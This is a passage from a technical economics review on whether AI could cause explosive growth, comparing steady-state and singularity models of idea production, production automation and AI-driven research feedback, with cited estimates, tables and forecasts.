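In 2019, Agrawal and colleagues gave a different reason, that unbounded growth would break any reasonable growth model. In most such models, as in Tsur and Zemel's, the interest rate equals ρ + σg, where g is the growth rate and ρ and σ again stand for impatience and reluctance to vary consumption. If ρ is 2 percent and σ is 1.5, the interest rate is 5 percent when growth is 2 percent, 8 percent at 4 percent growth and 47 percent at 30 percent growth. On a steady path the interest rate stays constant, so a firm can value a patent with a simple formula and a constant share of workers goes into research. On an explosive path the interest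 rate climbs without limit, and the model gives no value for consumption after the date of a singularity.

These difficulties are real, but an economist can still calculate growth, interest rates and research employment for every year before the singularity. The difficulties also apply to the 2019 model, which includes firms, consumers and capital, rather than to the four-stage model, which consists only of a rate of discovery and so has no interest rate.

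The historical argument carries more weight. Jones (2023) finds in *The Outlook for Long-Term Economic Growth* that American growth has been "surprisingly stable" at about 2 percent a year for 150 years. Electricity, motor vehicles, antibiotics and computers all came into wide use in that time, but none of them permanently raised the growth rate. Anyone who expects AI to raise growth to 4 percent, let alone 30, has to explain why its effect would be different.

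But this argument also counts against the model that Agrawal and colleagues chose. Under Romer's equation, any tool that makes researchers permanently more productive raises the growth rate permanently. Agrawal and colleagues compare AI to the microscope and the printing press, which were earlier tools for producing knowledge. If the equation were right, and nothing else had lowered growth, each such tool should have permanently raised the growth rate. A century and a half of stable growth fits Jones's equation better, because in that equation a better tool raises only the level of knowledge in the long run. So the evidence that makes 4 percent growth look ambitious is also a reason to doubt that a one-time improvement in AI could sustain it.

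The record doesn't show a steady state, either. Jones argues that American growth has been well above its long-run rate for more than 50 years because of rising education, a better allocation of talent and a rising share of people in research. None of these can continue indefinitely. If he is right, the baseline of 2 percent is itself transitional, and AI might have to raise research productivity a good deal just to keep growth from falling. Davidson points out that world economic growth accelerated over the last 10,000 years, which weakens the case for caution in another way.

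Agrawal and colleagues also expect AI's effects to differ widely between sectors, so that cost disease and other bottlenecks limit the overall gain. The evidence so far gives this some support. Their main example of success at the design stage is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. But Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, have found no sign that early-stage drug development is shifting toward the proteins AlphaFold newly covers.

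Differences between sectors are a good reason to expect less growth but a poor reason to study steady states, because an economy with unequal sectors may take a very long time to reach one. Suppose AI doubles growth to 4 percent in one half of the economy and leaves the other half at 2 percent. If the outputs of the two halves add up, overall growth starts at 3 percent and rises to 3.8 percent over a century, as the faster half comes to dominate. If output needs both in fixed proportions, growth stays at 2 percent and the extra discoveries are wasted. A model with a single ω for all of science cannot represent the difference between these cases.

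The best argument for restricting the analysis to steady-state growth may be that it is easier to measure what the analysis needs. Economists have estimated research productivity, ω, for whole economies and for single industries, and the four-stage model connects it to quantities a laboratory can count. A drug company, for example, knows roughly how many candidates it tests per chemist and what share of them work. Agrawal and colleagues therefore call for studies that follow research groups before and after they adopt AI, to estimate the productivity of each stage. No comparable programme exists for measuring θ, and the time to a singularity depends heavily on differences in θ too small for any laboratory to detect.

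However, ω can fall while each scientist finds more ideas a year, as in Jones's equation with φ between 0 and 1. Agrawal and colleagues think output per scientist, ωA, is arguably the more natural measure of productivity, and use ω mainly to stay consistent with earlier work.

### The question the model sets aside

Economists who disagree about explosive growth largely disagree about whether discoveries rise more or less than proportionally with existing knowledge, once every feedback is counted. A model that sets θ to zero and the exponent to 1 assumes the answer to this question, so it cannot provide evidence against an explosion.

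The natural reply is that every model holds some things fixed, and that the result can be read as conditional. If discoveries are exactly proportional to knowledge, then doubling research productivity doubles growth. This is worth knowing, and it would mislead only someone who took the 4 percent benchmark for a forecast or for an upper limit that the model had established. Agrawal and colleagues do not do this, but they say that their model accommodates both Acemoglu's view and Jones's. It accommodates Jones's belief that AI can change the production of ideas, but leaves out the possibility, raised in the passage they quote from him, that growth rates could speed up and perhaps even lead to a singularity.

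Proportionality is also a narrow case. Romer's equation gives constant growth only if the number of scientists is constant, and that number has risen for as long as people have counted it. *The Future of U.S. Economic Growth* (2014) reports that the American stock of ideas grew by 1.61 percent a year while research effort grew by 4.2 percent. Research productivity, ω in Romer's equation, must therefore have fallen by about 4 percent a year, halving every 16 or 17 years. An AI system that doubled research productivity once would offset 16 or 17 years of that decline.

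The long-run effect of doubling ω depends on why ω falls. Take an economy in which the number of researchers grows by 1 percent a year, ω falls by 1 percent a year and growth is a constant 2 percent. If ω falls with the calendar, for instance because research becomes a little more bureaucratic every year, then doubling it raises growth to 4 percent permanently. If ω falls because researchers use up the easy ideas, faster discovery makes it fall faster, and growth drifts back to 2 percent. The two economies have identical data before AI arrives, so an economist cannot tell from the record of steady growth which one describes the real economy.

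One defence of Romer's form is that every model with steady exponential growth needs an exactly proportional relationship somewhere. Jones puts his in population, which grows at a constant rate because births are proportional to the number of people. This is easier to defend than proportionality in ideas, since every birth requires parents, but it has its own problems now that birth rates are falling in most countries. Jones's version has the advantage of allowing any φ below 1, while Romer's works only at a single value.

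### What happens between two steady states

In the 2019 model, a rise in θ affects only the transition, because θ later returns to zero. A comparison of steady states therefore omits this change, which Agrawal and colleagues called the most interesting of those they considered.

A large temporary breakthrough can keep growth away from its steady-state rate long after the breakthrough ends. In Jones's equation with φ = 0.5, no duplication and a research workforce that grows by 1 percent a year, steady growth is 2 percent. If AI makes every researcher ten times as productive for 30 years, growth jumps to 20 percent and declines to 6 percent by year 30. If the growing complexity of the search then cancels the whole advantage, growth drops to 0.6 percent, because the workforce is now small relative to the stock of knowledge, and takes centuries to climb back towards 2 percent.

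Growth averages 10 percent over the 30 good years, and by the end the stock of knowledge is 11 times what it otherwise would have been. After a century the ratio is still nearly 5, but it eventually returns to 1. An economist who compared steady states would therefore report that AI had no effect on growth and no lasting effect on the level of knowledge, even though it would be the greatest economic change in history for the people alive at the time.

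The four-stage model avoids this problem because Romer's equation has no slow transition. When ω doubles, growth goes from 2 to 4 percent at once and stays there. Its results are therefore usable for the next ten years as well as the distant future, but only because the model assumes that each gain is permanent.

A similar objection concerns models that do reach a singularity. Ord thinks an equation that fails in year 50 could still describe the first 40 years better than any steady path would. He sketches how growth might unfold when AI systems improve AI. At first human researchers drive progress, which is exponential and fairly slow. As AI takes over more of the work, each round of improvement takes less time and the growth rate climbs. However, some steps can't get much shorter, and their lengths vary widely. New chip-making machines take decades to develop, while a better way of training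 a model may take months. Once the rounds are as short as they can be, growth settles at a much faster exponential rate, until AI approaches some ceiling.

On such a path, a comparison of steady states describes the slow and fast exponentials correctly but misses the climb between them. If the climb takes two years, missing it hardly matters to a historian of long-run growth, but it matters a great deal to a government that has to react during that time.

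Defenders of restricting analysis to steady states can answer that a singular model does not specify when its equation stops applying. The modeller has to choose that date, and close to the singularity, moving it by a few years can change the predicted stock of ideas a thousandfold. A steady-state model requires no such choice. This is a good reason not to trust the large numbers predicted near the singular date. The argument is weaker for the early part of the path, where growth has risen from 2 to perhaps 5 percent and the exact stopping date makes no difference.

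Agrawal and colleagues treat AI as a tool for human scientists because they expect human judgment to remain hard for AI to match over the relevant horizon, "say 10 years". Another difficulty is that a steady state describes a much longer period. The 7.1-fold rise in income requires the same division of labour between scientists and AI to last for 50 years.

Even ten years may be optimistic for parts of it. Agrawal and colleagues give ARC-AGI-2 as an example of the judgment that is hard for AI. It is a set of visual puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few examples. AI systems solved only a few percent of the puzzles when the test appeared in 2025, but by early 2026 the best systems solved 54.2 percent, against 60 percent for an individual human. Agrawal and colleagues expect the gap to narrow further, though not to close across the whole range of fields in which human judgment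 excels. If AI systems nevertheless come to supply judgment as well as search, they add to the number of researchers, S, which then grows with investment in computers. In that case, Romer's equation no longer gives steady growth, whatever happens to θ.

### The same tools in Jones's model

Under Jones's equation, a tool that doubles γ has only a level effect, like a doubling of δ. The steady-state growth rate is λn/(1 − φ), so to double growth permanently, AI has to raise φ enough to halve 1 − φ. If the research workforce grows by 1 percent a year and there is no duplication of research (λ = 1), raising φ from 0.5 to 0.75 increases steady-state growth from 2 to 4 percent a year.

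In the 2019 model, where φ measures access to knowledge, this is a large change. In an economy with 10,000 ideas, a researcher can use 100 of them when φ is 0.5 and 1,000 when it is 0.75. Discoveries per researcher therefore rise tenfold as soon as φ changes, and growth leaps from 2 to 20 percent before it declines towards 4. With more ideas at the start, the leap is larger:

| Ideas at the start | Growth right after φ rises to 0.75 | Growth after 50 years | Growth in the long run | Stock after 50 years (start = 1) |
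|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.3% | 5.1% | 4% | 17 |
| 10,000 | 20% | 7.8% | 4% | 324 |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | 9.3% | 4% | about 16,000 |

An economy that grew at a constant 4 percent would multiply its stock about sevenfold in 50 years. Describing the change as "a doubling of growth from 2 to 4 percent" therefore leaves out most of what happens within a lifetime.

But the table also gives a good reason to study steady states. Nobody knows whether an economy has a hundred ideas or a million, since the answer depends on what counts as one idea. The long-run growth rate is the only result in the table that doesn't depend on this number. It is 4 percent in every row, while the size of the leap varies.

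φ can also be estimated from actual growth. The figures in *The Future of U.S. Economic Growth* imply that 1/(1−φ) is about 0.38 and φ about −1.6, close to the value of −2 that Jones infers. Unlike the access exponent, this φ includes the depletion of easy ideas. To double steady-state growth, AI would have to raise φ to about −0.3. Growth would then rise from 1.6 to 3.2 percent if research effort kept growing by 4.2 percent a year, but only from 0.4 to 0.8 percent if research effort grew by 1 percent.

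At a φ of −0.3, ideas would still get harder to find. Each time the stock of knowledge doubled, a researcher's yearly output would fall by about a fifth, compared with about two thirds at −1.6. A lasting doubling of growth would therefore require AI to slow the depletion of easy ideas a great deal, and to keep doing so as knowledge grows, but not to reverse it.

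## Very fast growth from automating production

In the models so far, growth depends on ideas because adding machines brings diminishing returns. A second lathe is of little use to a workshop with one machinist. If machines could do all the work, the workshop could also buy a machine to run the second lathe. An economy could then use its output to build more labour as well as more equipment, without waiting for new ideas or a larger population.

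### Output in proportion to capital

Suppose that output is b times the capital stock, where capital includes robots and the computers that run AI workers. The economy saves a share s of its output and invests it in new capital, while a share w of existing capital wears out each year. The growth rate is then

g = s·b − w

Doubling the capital stock doubles both investment and wear, so the growth rate g stays the same however large the economy becomes. Such an economy is in a steady state, so studying only steady states doesn't exclude it. The four-stage model of Agrawal and colleagues leaves it out because the model contains no capital.

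The size of g depends mostly on b. In 2019 the United States had about $70 trillion of capital and produced about $20 trillion a year, which gives a b of about 0.29. If 20 percent of output were saved and 5 percent of capital wore out each year, growth would be only 0.7 percent a year. Very fast growth therefore requires machine workers that are cheap compared with what they produce.

Automating production might lead to very fast growth. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) gives the example of a $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of people who earn $30 an hour, and so pays for itself in six weeks. But robots also need buildings, materials and power, so b for the whole economy is much lower than for the first robot.

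Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, allow for this by combining AI workers with other capital the way economists usually combine human workers with capital. They estimate that the chips needed to match one human brain cost about $15,000. If AI software used the chips as efficiently as a brain uses its neurons, a dollar of capital would produce about $1.50 a year, five times as much as today. If 20 percent of output were saved, growth would be 30 percent a year before subtracting the wear on capital.

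Their formulas also give the effect of changing one assumption at a time:

| Change | Growth a year |
|---|---|
| None | 30% |
| Matching a brain takes ten times as much computation | 6% |
| Every AI worker also needs a $20,000 robot body | 17% |
| Investment takes two years on average to become usable capital | 21% |
| All capital wears out or becomes obsolete at 30% a year | 0% |
| Chips become ten times cheaper | 150% |

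Erdil and Besiroglu discuss most of these changes. They point out that even with 30 percent wear, an economy that saved 40 percent of its output, as some in East Asia have done, would still grow by 30 percent. They also expect chip prices to keep halving about every two and a half years, a tenfold fall in a little over eight years. But this does not make robot bodies cheaper, and if every worker needs a $20,000 body, a tenfold fall in chip prices raises growth only from 17 to 23 percent.

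Binder uses the American input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, instead of a single figure for b. If robots and chips replaced all human labour, and the economy reinvested as much as it could, physical output would double roughly every year. Construction delays lengthen the doubling time to somewhat under two years. An economy that reinvested half its output would double every 20 months, growing about 52 percent a year.

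Making robots and chips ten times more expensive hardly changes Binder's result, but making AI workers ten times more expensive cuts Erdil and Besiroglu's growth rate from 30 to 6 percent. The results differ because Binder assumes that a tonne of steel takes as much work to make as it did in 2017, so little investment goes to workers when they are cheap. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, the economy puts 70 percent of investment into workers however cheap they are, and employs far more of them when they are cheap. Nobody knows which assumption is closer to how a fully automated economy would organise production.

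Binder's figures are also for an economy that already consists mainly of machinery, materials and energy. If growth started from today's factories, overall production would take several years to double. Electricity generation would double in about four years and again in another two.

### When the growth rate itself keeps rising

If technology also improves, b rises and growth accelerates. If b rises by a steady 1 percent a year, the growth rate also rises by about 1 percent of itself each year, so output grows double exponentially. If the economy pays for the improvements out of its growing output, output can reach a finite-time singularity.

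To find out when, let output be

Y = A·K^d

Here K stands for every input the economy can accumulate, including AI workers, and d measures the returns to scale on those inputs. If d is 1, doubling all of them doubles output. A again stands for ideas and follows Jones's equation, but with research spending in place of the number of researchers. In Jones's steady state, ideas grow λ/(1−φ) times as fast as research. Erdil and Besiroglu call this factor the returns to idea production, r.

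Suppose that output grows at rate g and that constant shares of it go to research and to new capital. Research spending and the capital stock then also grow at g. Ideas grow at r·g, and K^d grows at d·g, so together they make output grow at

(r + d)·g

If r + d equals 1, this matches the growth rate we started with, so the economy can keep growing at a constant rate. If r + d is less than 1, output grows more slowly than the spending meant to sustain it, and growth fades unless the population grows. If r + d is greater than 1, the growth rate rises without limit, and Erdil and Besiroglu prove that output then reaches infinity in finite time.

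They take r ≈ 0.32 from a 2020 study of American productivity by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. At that value, ideas grow by 3.2 percent a year when research spending grows by 10 percent. With d = 1, capital contributes the full 10 percent, so output grows by 13.2 percent, which allows research spending to grow even faster. With d = 0.6, output grows by only 9.2 percent. The threshold between the two cases is d = 1 − 0.32 = 0.68, where doubling the number of machines and AI workers would raise output by only 60 percent.

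There is a simple argument that d should be well above this. In Hear This Idea's *Tamay Besiroglu on Explosive Growth from AI*, Besiroglu argues that production can be scaled up by copying what already exists, so a company that doubles its chips can produce twice as much AI output. He adds that estimates for the American economy put the returns to labour and capital at about 1 or slightly less. However, an economy that had grown a hundredfold might have run short of something it could not copy, and estimates from today's economy would not reveal this.

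The condition also helps explain the past. Ronald Lee modelled a feedback in which higher output supported more people, so the economy could accumulate labour. Davidson argues that this feedback ended because birth rates fell as people became richer. Full automation would restore it, with machines in place of people. Erdil and Besiroglu concede that other explanations of economic history, such as the quality of institutions, would make the prediction less certain.

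The condition doesn't determine how fast growth accelerates. With d = 1 and no duplicated research, a tenfold rise in output eventually raises the growth rate by about 75 percent. An economy that started at 2 percent growth and followed this rule would take about 200 years to reach the singularity, and its growth would exceed 30 percent only in the last 14 years. With d = 0.7, just above the threshold, reaching the singularity would take about 2,500 years. Growth of 30 percent soon after automation therefore has to come from cheap machine workers, with the feedback from ideas adding to it later.

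*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) reaches a similar result with data instead of research. A larger economy generates more data to train on, which raises productivity. Growth is explosive if productivity rises with any positive power of output. Accumulating data or capital alone gives only finite growth.

### Automating production and automating research

*Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek 2023, revised September 2025, published in the *Annual Review of Economics* in 2026) reviews models of automating production and of automating research. Its most robust finding is that automating production alone would greatly raise growth, while automating research alone would speed up that rise but might not cause it.

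The sum r + d shows why. Today people do most of the work and capital earns about a third of income, so d is about a third. Automating research lets the economy convert output into research, but with r also about a third, the sum is only two thirds. The long-run growth rate of technology rises from a third of the population's growth rate to a half. Automating production raises d itself to nearly 1. (Research automation could still cause an explosion if r turned out to be much higher for AI researchers than for people.)

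Automation can produce very fast growth even if machines do not match people perfectly at every task. It is enough for capital and labour to be "gross substitutes", meaning that when human work becomes 1 percent more expensive relative to machines, firms raise their ratio of machines to workers by more than 1 percent. Most estimates for today's economy put the increase below 1 percent. But Trammell and Korinek argue that if people can build a machine that does all work, however expensive the machine is, rising wages will eventually make it worth building.

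They also consider automating only the production of machines. If the machine stock grows by 30 percent a year, but making consumer goods still requires human workers and capital earns a third of the income from making them, consumption grows by 10 percent a year. In most of their other cases, labour's share of income falls towards zero, though wages can rise or fall.

Saving affects growth as much as technology does. In the simple equation, with b = 0.5 and 5 percent wear, halving the saving rate from 30 to 15 percent cuts growth from 10 to 2.5 percent. A model by the economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde gives a similar range, depending on how saving responds to automation, according to EconoTimes' *Economist's Automation Model Puts Annual Growth at 11.7% or 2.2%* (2026).

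Automation could reduce saving by reducing wages. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, define "breakaway" as the point at which the income of machines and their owners provides enough saving to pay for further automation. Before that point, automation that displaces workers too quickly can reduce the saving that funds it. Over the long run, however, Trammell and Korinek show that if technology keeps raising the return on capital, people whose willingness to postpone consumption stays constant will not cut their saving enough to stop growth from accelerating.

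### Nine objections and the odds

Like Davidson, Erdil and Besiroglu set the threshold for "explosive growth" at 30 percent a year. World output must exceed 130 percent of its highest level in any earlier year, which rules out a mere recovery from a disaster. They consider nine reasons why growth might stay below that threshold even if AI could do nearly all work, and assign each a range of probabilities:

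| Objection | Chance that it blocks 30 percent growth |
|---|---|
| Regulation holds back AI | 10–33% |
| Land, energy or other inputs run short | 10–33% |
| Automation spreads over many decades | 10–33% |
| AI is too hard to control for firms to deploy it widely | 10–33% |
| Official statistics miss the growth | 10–33% |
| Research is harder than expected | 1–10% |
| People insist on goods and services from other people | 1–10% |
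| Earlier technologies did not speed up growth | 1–10% |
| Physics sets a limit | 1–10% |

They judge growth above the threshold this century "about as likely as not" (33 to 66 percent on their scale) if AI that can do most or all work arrives in that time. They consider a probability below 20 percent unreasonably low.

These odds depend on the objections being correlated. Suppose each objection in the upper group has a 20 percent chance of being decisive and each in the lower group 5 percent. If they were independent, the chance that none of them blocked 30 percent growth would be only 27 percent. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that the real chance is higher because the objections share causes. For example, if very capable AI is good at getting around one bottleneck, it is probably good at getting around others.

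**Regulation.** Governments could restrict large training runs, require human supervision in courts and hospitals, or limit the data that developers may use. Erdil and Besiroglu think the economic and military rewards are so large that such rules would resemble arms control, which has slowed the spread of nuclear weapons without stopping it. They also note that England tried to keep its textile technology from the 1780s to the 1840s by banning the export of machines and the emigration of skilled workers, but smugglers defeated the bans. Binder similarly expects factories to move to whichever state or country allows them.

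The English case shows how hard it is to keep a technology from spreading abroad, but it is weak evidence about whether governments can slow its use at home. They can do so without banning anything. Rinehart (2024), in *Transformative Growth with AI Is Likely. Explosive Growth Is Science Fiction*, points out that data centres need permits and that businesses take time to reorganise. American industry took about 50 years to switch from steam to electricity. In Erdil and Besiroglu's own model of delays, lengthening the average wait for new capital from two years to five cuts growth from 21 to 16 percent, which is still extraordinary but well below their threshold.

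**Physical limits.** Trammell and Korinek note that people use less than one five-thousandth as much energy as sunlight brings to the Earth's surface. Buildings and cities cover about 1.5 percent of habitable land, so output could grow roughly a hundredfold before land ran out, even without gains in efficiency. That would take 18 years at 30 percent annual growth. Cheap oil would run out much sooner. Binder estimates that replacing fossil fuels with solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants would lengthen the doubling time from about one year to nearly two.

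Scarce resources can slow growth before they run out, but the effect depends on how well other inputs can replace them. Less than 5 percent of income now goes to natural resources. If that share stayed at 5 percent, d would be 0.95, and r + d would still be well above 1. Even if technology improved at a fixed 1 percent a year, automating production would raise steady growth from 1.5 to 20 percent. But if resources are hard to replace, their share of income rises as the number of machines grows, and growth eventually depends on finding ways to use them more efficiently.

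Erdil and Besiroglu also consider bottlenecks that nobody has thought of. Growth has sped up about thirtyfold since the agricultural era, and one major bottleneck has appeared in that time, when population stopped rising with output. Extrapolating from this one case gives a 40 percent chance that another appears before growth speeds up tenfold. They settle on a lower figure because none of the bottlenecks they examined seems likely to limit growth that soon.

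**Demand.** Binder calculates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. At 30 percent annual growth, output would reach that level in about nine years, and people might want more after that. But demand for machine-made goods can keep rising while their share of spending falls. As these goods become cheaper, people may spend most of their income on things that machines do not provide, such as human care. Physical output could then double every year or two while GDP grew far more slowly. For this reason, Binder makes no prediction about GDP, and the input-output result doesn't show that the economy would pass Erdil and Besiroglu's threshold.

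### Forecasts since 2023

Erdil and Besiroglu's research organisation, Epoch AI, has since built a model called GATE, in which investors decide how much to spend on AI. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that growth in the model can exceed 20 percent a year once AI can do 30 percent of tasks, and that it exceeds 30 percent a year when AI can do 50 to 70 percent of tasks. Adding uncertainty for investors, weaker incentives for AI research and obstacles to changing jobs lowers growth, but it still reaches 12 percent a year when AI can do 40 percent of tasks.

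GATE also predicted growth of 23 percent in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho themselves call extremely unlikely. It put the best level of AI investment for 2025 at $25 trillion, fifty times the $500 billion planned over several years for the largest announced project. Potlogea and Ho suggest that the world may be investing too little, but they cannot fully explain the gap. The simpler explanation is that investors face obstacles or risks that the model leaves out. These obstacles would probably slow growth too, so the gap is a reason to discount the model's dates.

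Sceptics have become more specific about timing. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) expect AI's capabilities to keep growing explosively but consider economic growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They think 4 to 5 percent is a more reasonable baseline. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) model three scenarios for the years to 2030. Growth reaches double digits only in the most extreme scenario, and in the mildest, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth by 2030.

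Moll and Imas make no claim about 2080 or 2100. Their forecast is therefore compatible with Erdil and Besiroglu's odds, which cover the whole century and assume that AI able to do nearly all work has arrived.

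## Very fast growth from automating research

AI systems can work in laboratories as well as in factories and offices, and some of those laboratories develop AI. Better AI then does more research, some of which improves AI further. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that this process would end in an "intelligence explosion". In the production models, an economy has to build more machines to get more labour, whereas here a better algorithm gets more research out of existing machines.

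### The feedback equation

Ord sets out the usual model. Let C be the computing power devoted to AI research, and let A be the efficiency of the AI software, meaning the research labour it supplies per unit of computing power. The total labour is

L = CA

so doubling either C or A doubles the number of AI researchers. (The equation leaves out human researchers, on the assumption that AI does nearly all the work.) Jones's knowledge production function, with β written for 1 − φ, is

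dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

Here β measures how fast ideas get harder to find, and has nothing to do with discovery productivity in the search model. With a fixed number of researchers, each doubling of A divides its growth rate by 2^β. Putting CA in place of L gives

dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

Dividing by A gives a growth rate proportional to A^(λ−β). When efficiency doubles, the extra researchers multiply the growth rate by 2^λ, while the greater difficulty of finding ideas divides it by 2^β. If λ exceeds β, then by Ord's integral test A reaches infinity in finite time, even if the number of chips stays fixed.

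The table follows three AI systems with λ = 0.75 and fixed computing power. Efficiency starts at 1 in each case and initially grows fast enough to double in a year.

| β | Effect of each doubling on the growth rate | After 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Falls by 16% | 1.9 | 12 | 56 |
| 0.75 | None | 2.0 | 32 | 1,024 |
| 0.5 | Rises by 19% | 2.1 | 3,100 | Infinite since year 5.8 |

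With β = 1, the AI researchers keep improving their own software, but each doubling takes longer than the last. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives the Xerox 914 as an extreme example of a weak feedback loop. The 914, the first successful plain-paper copier, saved researchers trips to the library from 1959 onwards. It presumably also helped Xerox's engineers design the next copier, but the gain was so small that the loop stopped almost at once.

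The time to the singularity is 1/((λ−β)g) years, where g is the initial growth rate. This explains why models of AI progress can produce a singularity within years while models of the economy take centuries. With λ = 0.75 and β = 0.5, software that starts by doubling every year reaches the singularity in 5.8 years, but an economy that starts at 2 percent growth takes 200 years.

### Is λ larger than β?

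Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes the conventional test for explosive growth. If algorithms have improved faster than research inputs have grown, growth should become explosive once the algorithms do the research. The test relies on Jones's steady state, in which the level of technology A grows λ/β times as fast as research input L. Faster growth in A than in L therefore implies that λ/β, which is r in Erdil and Besiroglu's model, is above 1.

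Trammell and Korinek collect estimates that fall on both sides of 1:

| Area of research | λ/β |
|---|---|
| Whole economy | About 1/3 |
| Whole economy, corrected for researchers' falling average ability | About 3/5 |
| AI software | Above 1 |
| Computer chips | About 5 |

The correction in the second row matters because research has drawn in less able people as it has expanded, whereas a laboratory can run many copies of its best AI model. The computing power that AI software needs for a given ability has roughly halved each year, so its efficiency has grown somewhat faster than the number of AI researchers. The efficiency of chips has grown about five times as fast as the workforce that improves them. Trammell and Korinek caution that the software and chip figures ignore other inputs and discoveries borrowed from other fields, so the true ratios may be lower.

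Even an accurate estimate of the ratio λ/β would not determine how fast the explosion happens. If λ were 0.15 and β were 0.1, the ratio would still be 1.5, as in the explosive case above, but the singularity would come after 29 years instead of 5.8. A low λ means that researchers working in parallel add little, perhaps because each experiment has to wait for the result of the one before. λ is much harder to estimate from historical data than λ/β.

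A different objection concerns what the model counts as labour. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) points out that the standard model implausibly implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. The paper therefore separates efficiency from capability, which it defines as the share of research tasks that AI can perform. More efficient software provides more copies of an AI researcher but does not help with a task that none of the copies can do.

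The same fact could also make progress faster than the equation predicts. In 1999, Garry Kasparov won a chess game against tens of thousands of people who voted on their moves with advice from four strong players. If ability matters that much, a laboratory may gain more from a smarter AI researcher than from many additional copies. AI systems could also work on becoming more intelligent, so Ord regards the efficiency model as something of a lower bound. But this holds only if the first systems can already do all the research.

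### Automating research across the economy

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones model the automation of research into ideas of every kind. They divide research into tasks, such as ordering supplies, analysing data and running experiments, and let machines take over a growing share. In their main case, people remain essential for the other tasks. A one-time automation of some tasks then has only a level effect if φ is below 1.

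Continuing automation has a growth effect, because the same researchers can concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks. The economy with φ = 0.5, no duplication of research and 1 percent growth in the number of researchers grows at 2 percent in the steady state. If research needs all its tasks in fixed proportions and machines take over 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year, the number of researchers per remaining task grows by 2 percent a year instead of 1, and steady-state growth doubles to 4 percent. Agrawal and colleagues would call this change transformational, and it doesn't require AI to do everything or φ to change.

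When machines can do every research task, the equation becomes

dA/dt = K·A^φ

where K is capital. Capital grows with output and output grows with A, so the equation behaves much like one with A^(1+φ). If φ is positive, income reaches infinity in finite time, which Aghion and colleagues call a Type II explosion. (In a Type I explosion, the growth rate rises without limit but output is finite at every date.) Since λ is 1 here, a positive φ is the same condition as λ > β. Charles Jones's estimate of about −2 for the American economy is well short of it.

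Automating production as well makes an explosion easier. Aghion and colleagues consider an economy in which each task keeps a constant share of spending, so that people limit output less severely. Let *a* be the share of research tasks that machines do and *p* the share of production tasks. If output is proportional to A, their condition for a singularity amounts to

a/(1−φ) + p > 1

With φ = 0.5, automating half of each is more than enough. If machines do all the research, the condition reduces to Erdil and Besiroglu's, r + d > 1. One step in the original proof was wrong. Jones has marked it in a corrected copy, where he credits Philip Trammell with a valid proof and links to another by ChatGPT 5.2 Pro.

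The profit motive could stop such an explosion. A company that invents a better product earns a return only until the next invention replaces it. If machines make that replacement come almost immediately, the company has no time to recover its costs, and it stops paying for the research that still needs people.

### AI progress and economic growth

Tom Davidson, whose 2021 report set the threshold of 30 percent growth, has since studied feedback within AI research with several co-authors. He and Daniel Eth argue in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown. If so, the first AI systems that can fully automate AI development could lead to far more advanced ones within months, on the same computers.

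This prediction concerns software. AI could also help to design better chips or to build more of them, and each of these creates a feedback loop of its own. In Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* (2025), Davidson and two co-authors give rough odds that each loop could sustain accelerating progress by itself:

| Feedback loop | Chance that it is enough |
|---|---|
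| Better software | 50% |
| Better chip technology | 65% |
| More chip production | 80% |

The loops can also combine. Suppose research labour equals software efficiency times chip efficiency, and that when labour grows at rate g, software efficiency grows at 0.7g and chip efficiency at 0.5g. Neither alone would keep labour growing at g, but together they make it grow at 1.2g, so growth accelerates. The odds for the separate loops therefore understate the chance of acceleration when all three operate.

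*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends this reasoning to a network of research sectors. Progress in one sector makes research in others more productive, and higher output pays for more research. Growth explodes if these technological and economic feedback loops together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, a singularity follows within six years when AI does all software research and only 5 percent of research in other sectors.

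Without such links between sectors, an explosion in AI software could leave most of the economy unchanged. Aghion and colleagues think it uncontroversial that output needs physical tasks, so even unlimited intelligence might have only a modest direct effect on it. For a larger effect, AI would have to discover better ways to do the physical tasks. Aghion and colleagues show that output can then explode too, but only if these discoveries keep raising physical productivity without reaching a natural limit. The six-year result therefore depends on assumptions about factories and laboratories as well as on progress in software, which is better documented.

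### Three centuries of progress in ten years

Technology could also advance very quickly without any explosion. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* calculates what would happen if AI research effort kept growing fast. It uses Jones's equation with λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4, values estimated for the American economy. In the baseline, the number of researchers grows by 4 percent a year, so total factor productivity grows by 0.75 × 4/2.4 = 1.25 percent a year.

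The paper's conservative scenario begins when AI systems together do as much research as all human researchers. Research effort then grows fivefold a year, because computing power doubles each year and better algorithms multiply its effect by 2.5. After ten years, research effort is about ten million times as large. The paper reports that productivity rises about fiftyfold, which would take more than 300 years at the baseline rate. Solving the equation with the same inputs gives a smaller rise of about 33-fold, or 280 years of progress. Both results are far more than the "century in a decade" that the paper argues for.

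Growth doesn't explode in this scenario, because β is much larger than λ and the fivefold growth is assumed rather than produced by feedback. If the fivefold growth continued indefinitely, productivity growth would level off at about 50 percent a year, so restricting the analysis to steady states wouldn't exclude this scenario. It would, however, miss the decade of transition that the paper is about.

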